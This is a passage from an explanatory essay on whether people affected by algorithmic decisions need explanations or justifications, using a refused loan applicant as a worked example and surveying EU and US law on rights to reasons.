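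The same is true of an algorithm's decisions. Suppose a hospital is short of beds during a flu outbreak, uses an algorithm to rank patients, and says that it treated the sickest first. Anyone with access to the records can check whether it did. They can also ask whether the rule was fair, and whether the hospital's measure of sickness overlooks serious illness in Black patients. They can do all this without knowing how the algorithm calculated the ranking.

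Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, and that a reliable system can deserve trust without an explanation if its decisions are justifiable. They also argue that understanding a system is not enough for trust. They imagine an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. It is simple, transparent and sensible, except that it gives lower priority to patients who drive red sports cars, so anyone who understood it completely would trust it less.

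This is a good answer to the claim that explanations are worthless because people invent them, since an invented reason can still be a good one. But a justification can also hide how a decision was made. Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman because of her postcode, and an employee then finds large debts in her file. Large debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, so the justification seems sound if we look only at her case. We could catch the lender by finding that it lent to people with similar debts in other postcodes, but that requires records of many decisions.

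A justification also can't resolve her complaint if the postcode was a stand-in for race, because the actual reason for the refusal wronged her even if the lender could have refused her on other grounds. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can produce false justifications, and that some may use them only to keep people quiet. They reply that requiring a reason at least gives other people something to examine.

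### What a refused borrower can do with a reason

Suppose a bank refuses Anna a loan. It could tell her that its model predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, but she still wouldn't know whether the model was wrong about her.

The bank could instead tell her that her debts of £18,000 are 60% of her income and that its limit is 40%. She could then respond in several ways, most of which don't depend on whether her debts were the real cause of the refusal.

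| What Anna can do | Example | Does the stated reason have to be the real cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | She shows that she repaid £8,000 in March, so her debts are 33% of her income | No. The bank has to change its decision or find another reason |
| Dispute the rule | She argues that the bank should count her regular overtime as income | No |
| Complain of unequal treatment | She discovers that the bank lent to a neighbour whose debts were 70% of his income | No. The bank has broken its own rule |
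| Change her finances and reapply | She pays off £6,000 to get down to 40% | Yes. Otherwise the bank may refuse her again |

Post hoc explanations can do harm in the case described in the last row. Babic and colleagues point out that LIME explains a refusal by fitting a straight line to the model's behaviour near one applicant, and if that behaviour is curved, the line becomes inaccurate further away. Suppose Anna earns £30,000 and needs 20 more points on the bank's score, and each extra £1,000 of income currently adds 2 points. The straight line implies that she needs to earn £40,000. But if each £1,000 above £35,000 adds only half a point, an income of £40,000 would add only 12.5 points, and she would need to earn £55,000.

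The bank can avoid this mistake without understanding its model, just by running it again with £40,000 as her income and seeing whether the answer changes. A loan application is also a table of meaningful facts, and Cynthia Rudin thinks simple models can usually match neural networks on that sort of data. If Rudin is right, lenders could give accurate reasons and still predict about as well.

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want decisions that others can challenge. Suppose a black box makes 5 errors in every 100 loan decisions and an interpretable model makes 7, of which 4 are wrongful refusals. If 3 of those 4 applicants see the faulty reason and get the decision reversed, the interpretable model ends up with 4 errors to the black box's 5. Challenges correct only wrongful refusals, because applicants don't contest loans they shouldn't have got. The benefit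 also depends on how many wrongly refused applicants complain, which a lender would have to measure.

Other arguments for giving reasons don't depend on results. Buijsman cites philosophers who think a defendant should have the chance to speak at her trial even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing her. Another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, argues that people need to know how an institution makes decisions so that they can plan their lives around its rules and hold it to account for its mistakes. Publishing a system's goals and error rates would help people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't help Anna show that the bank had got her own case wrong.

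Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the decision, which doesn't require every AI system to be explainable. Officials can use a black box for part of the work if they can explain the decision without referring to it. For example, a loan officer might let a black box pick out applications to check for fraud, then make the decision herself based on income and debts. Buijsman would avoid systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. This distinction could be hard to enforce, because an officer who has seen the system's recommendation may just look for reasons to agree with it.

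### What the law requires

European law has given people some right to reasons since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Zerilli and colleagues explain that the regulation restricts certain fully automated decisions and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a non-binding introductory passage, so it was unclear how much explanation people could demand.

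The EU Court of Justice made this much clearer in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claimed its method was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

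The words "actually applied" rule out a justification written afterwards without regard to what the system did. The court was asking for a faithful explanation, but one more like Mary's than like a list of weights.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision with serious effects on someone. It covers systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, among others. People may have to wait to use it, because an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. A cancer detector counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 doesn't entitle a patient to know why it flagged her scan. She needs that right less than Anna does, since a biopsy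 can show whether the detector was correct.

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy the regulation, and the bank's 95% accuracy figure would give her even less information about why she was refused.

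Outside lending, American law gives people much less right to an explanation. An American can find out why a bank refused her a credit card more easily than why an algorithm rated her as dangerous. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, whose six-year sentence in Wisconsin rested partly on a risk score from a commercial algorithm. He appealed, arguing that the company's secrecy prevented anyone from understanding how the algorithm had rated him. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, though it said that such a score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence.

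Only some of these laws apply a double standard. The European rights cover only automated decisions and AI systems, so someone turned down by a human clerk can't use them. The American rule on credit dates from the 1970s and applies equally to a loan officer's hunch and a neural network's score. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends the same approach for government agencies. An agency that uses AI would owe people the same explanation, in ordinary language, that it already owes them when an official decides, and it would remain fully responsible for the decision.
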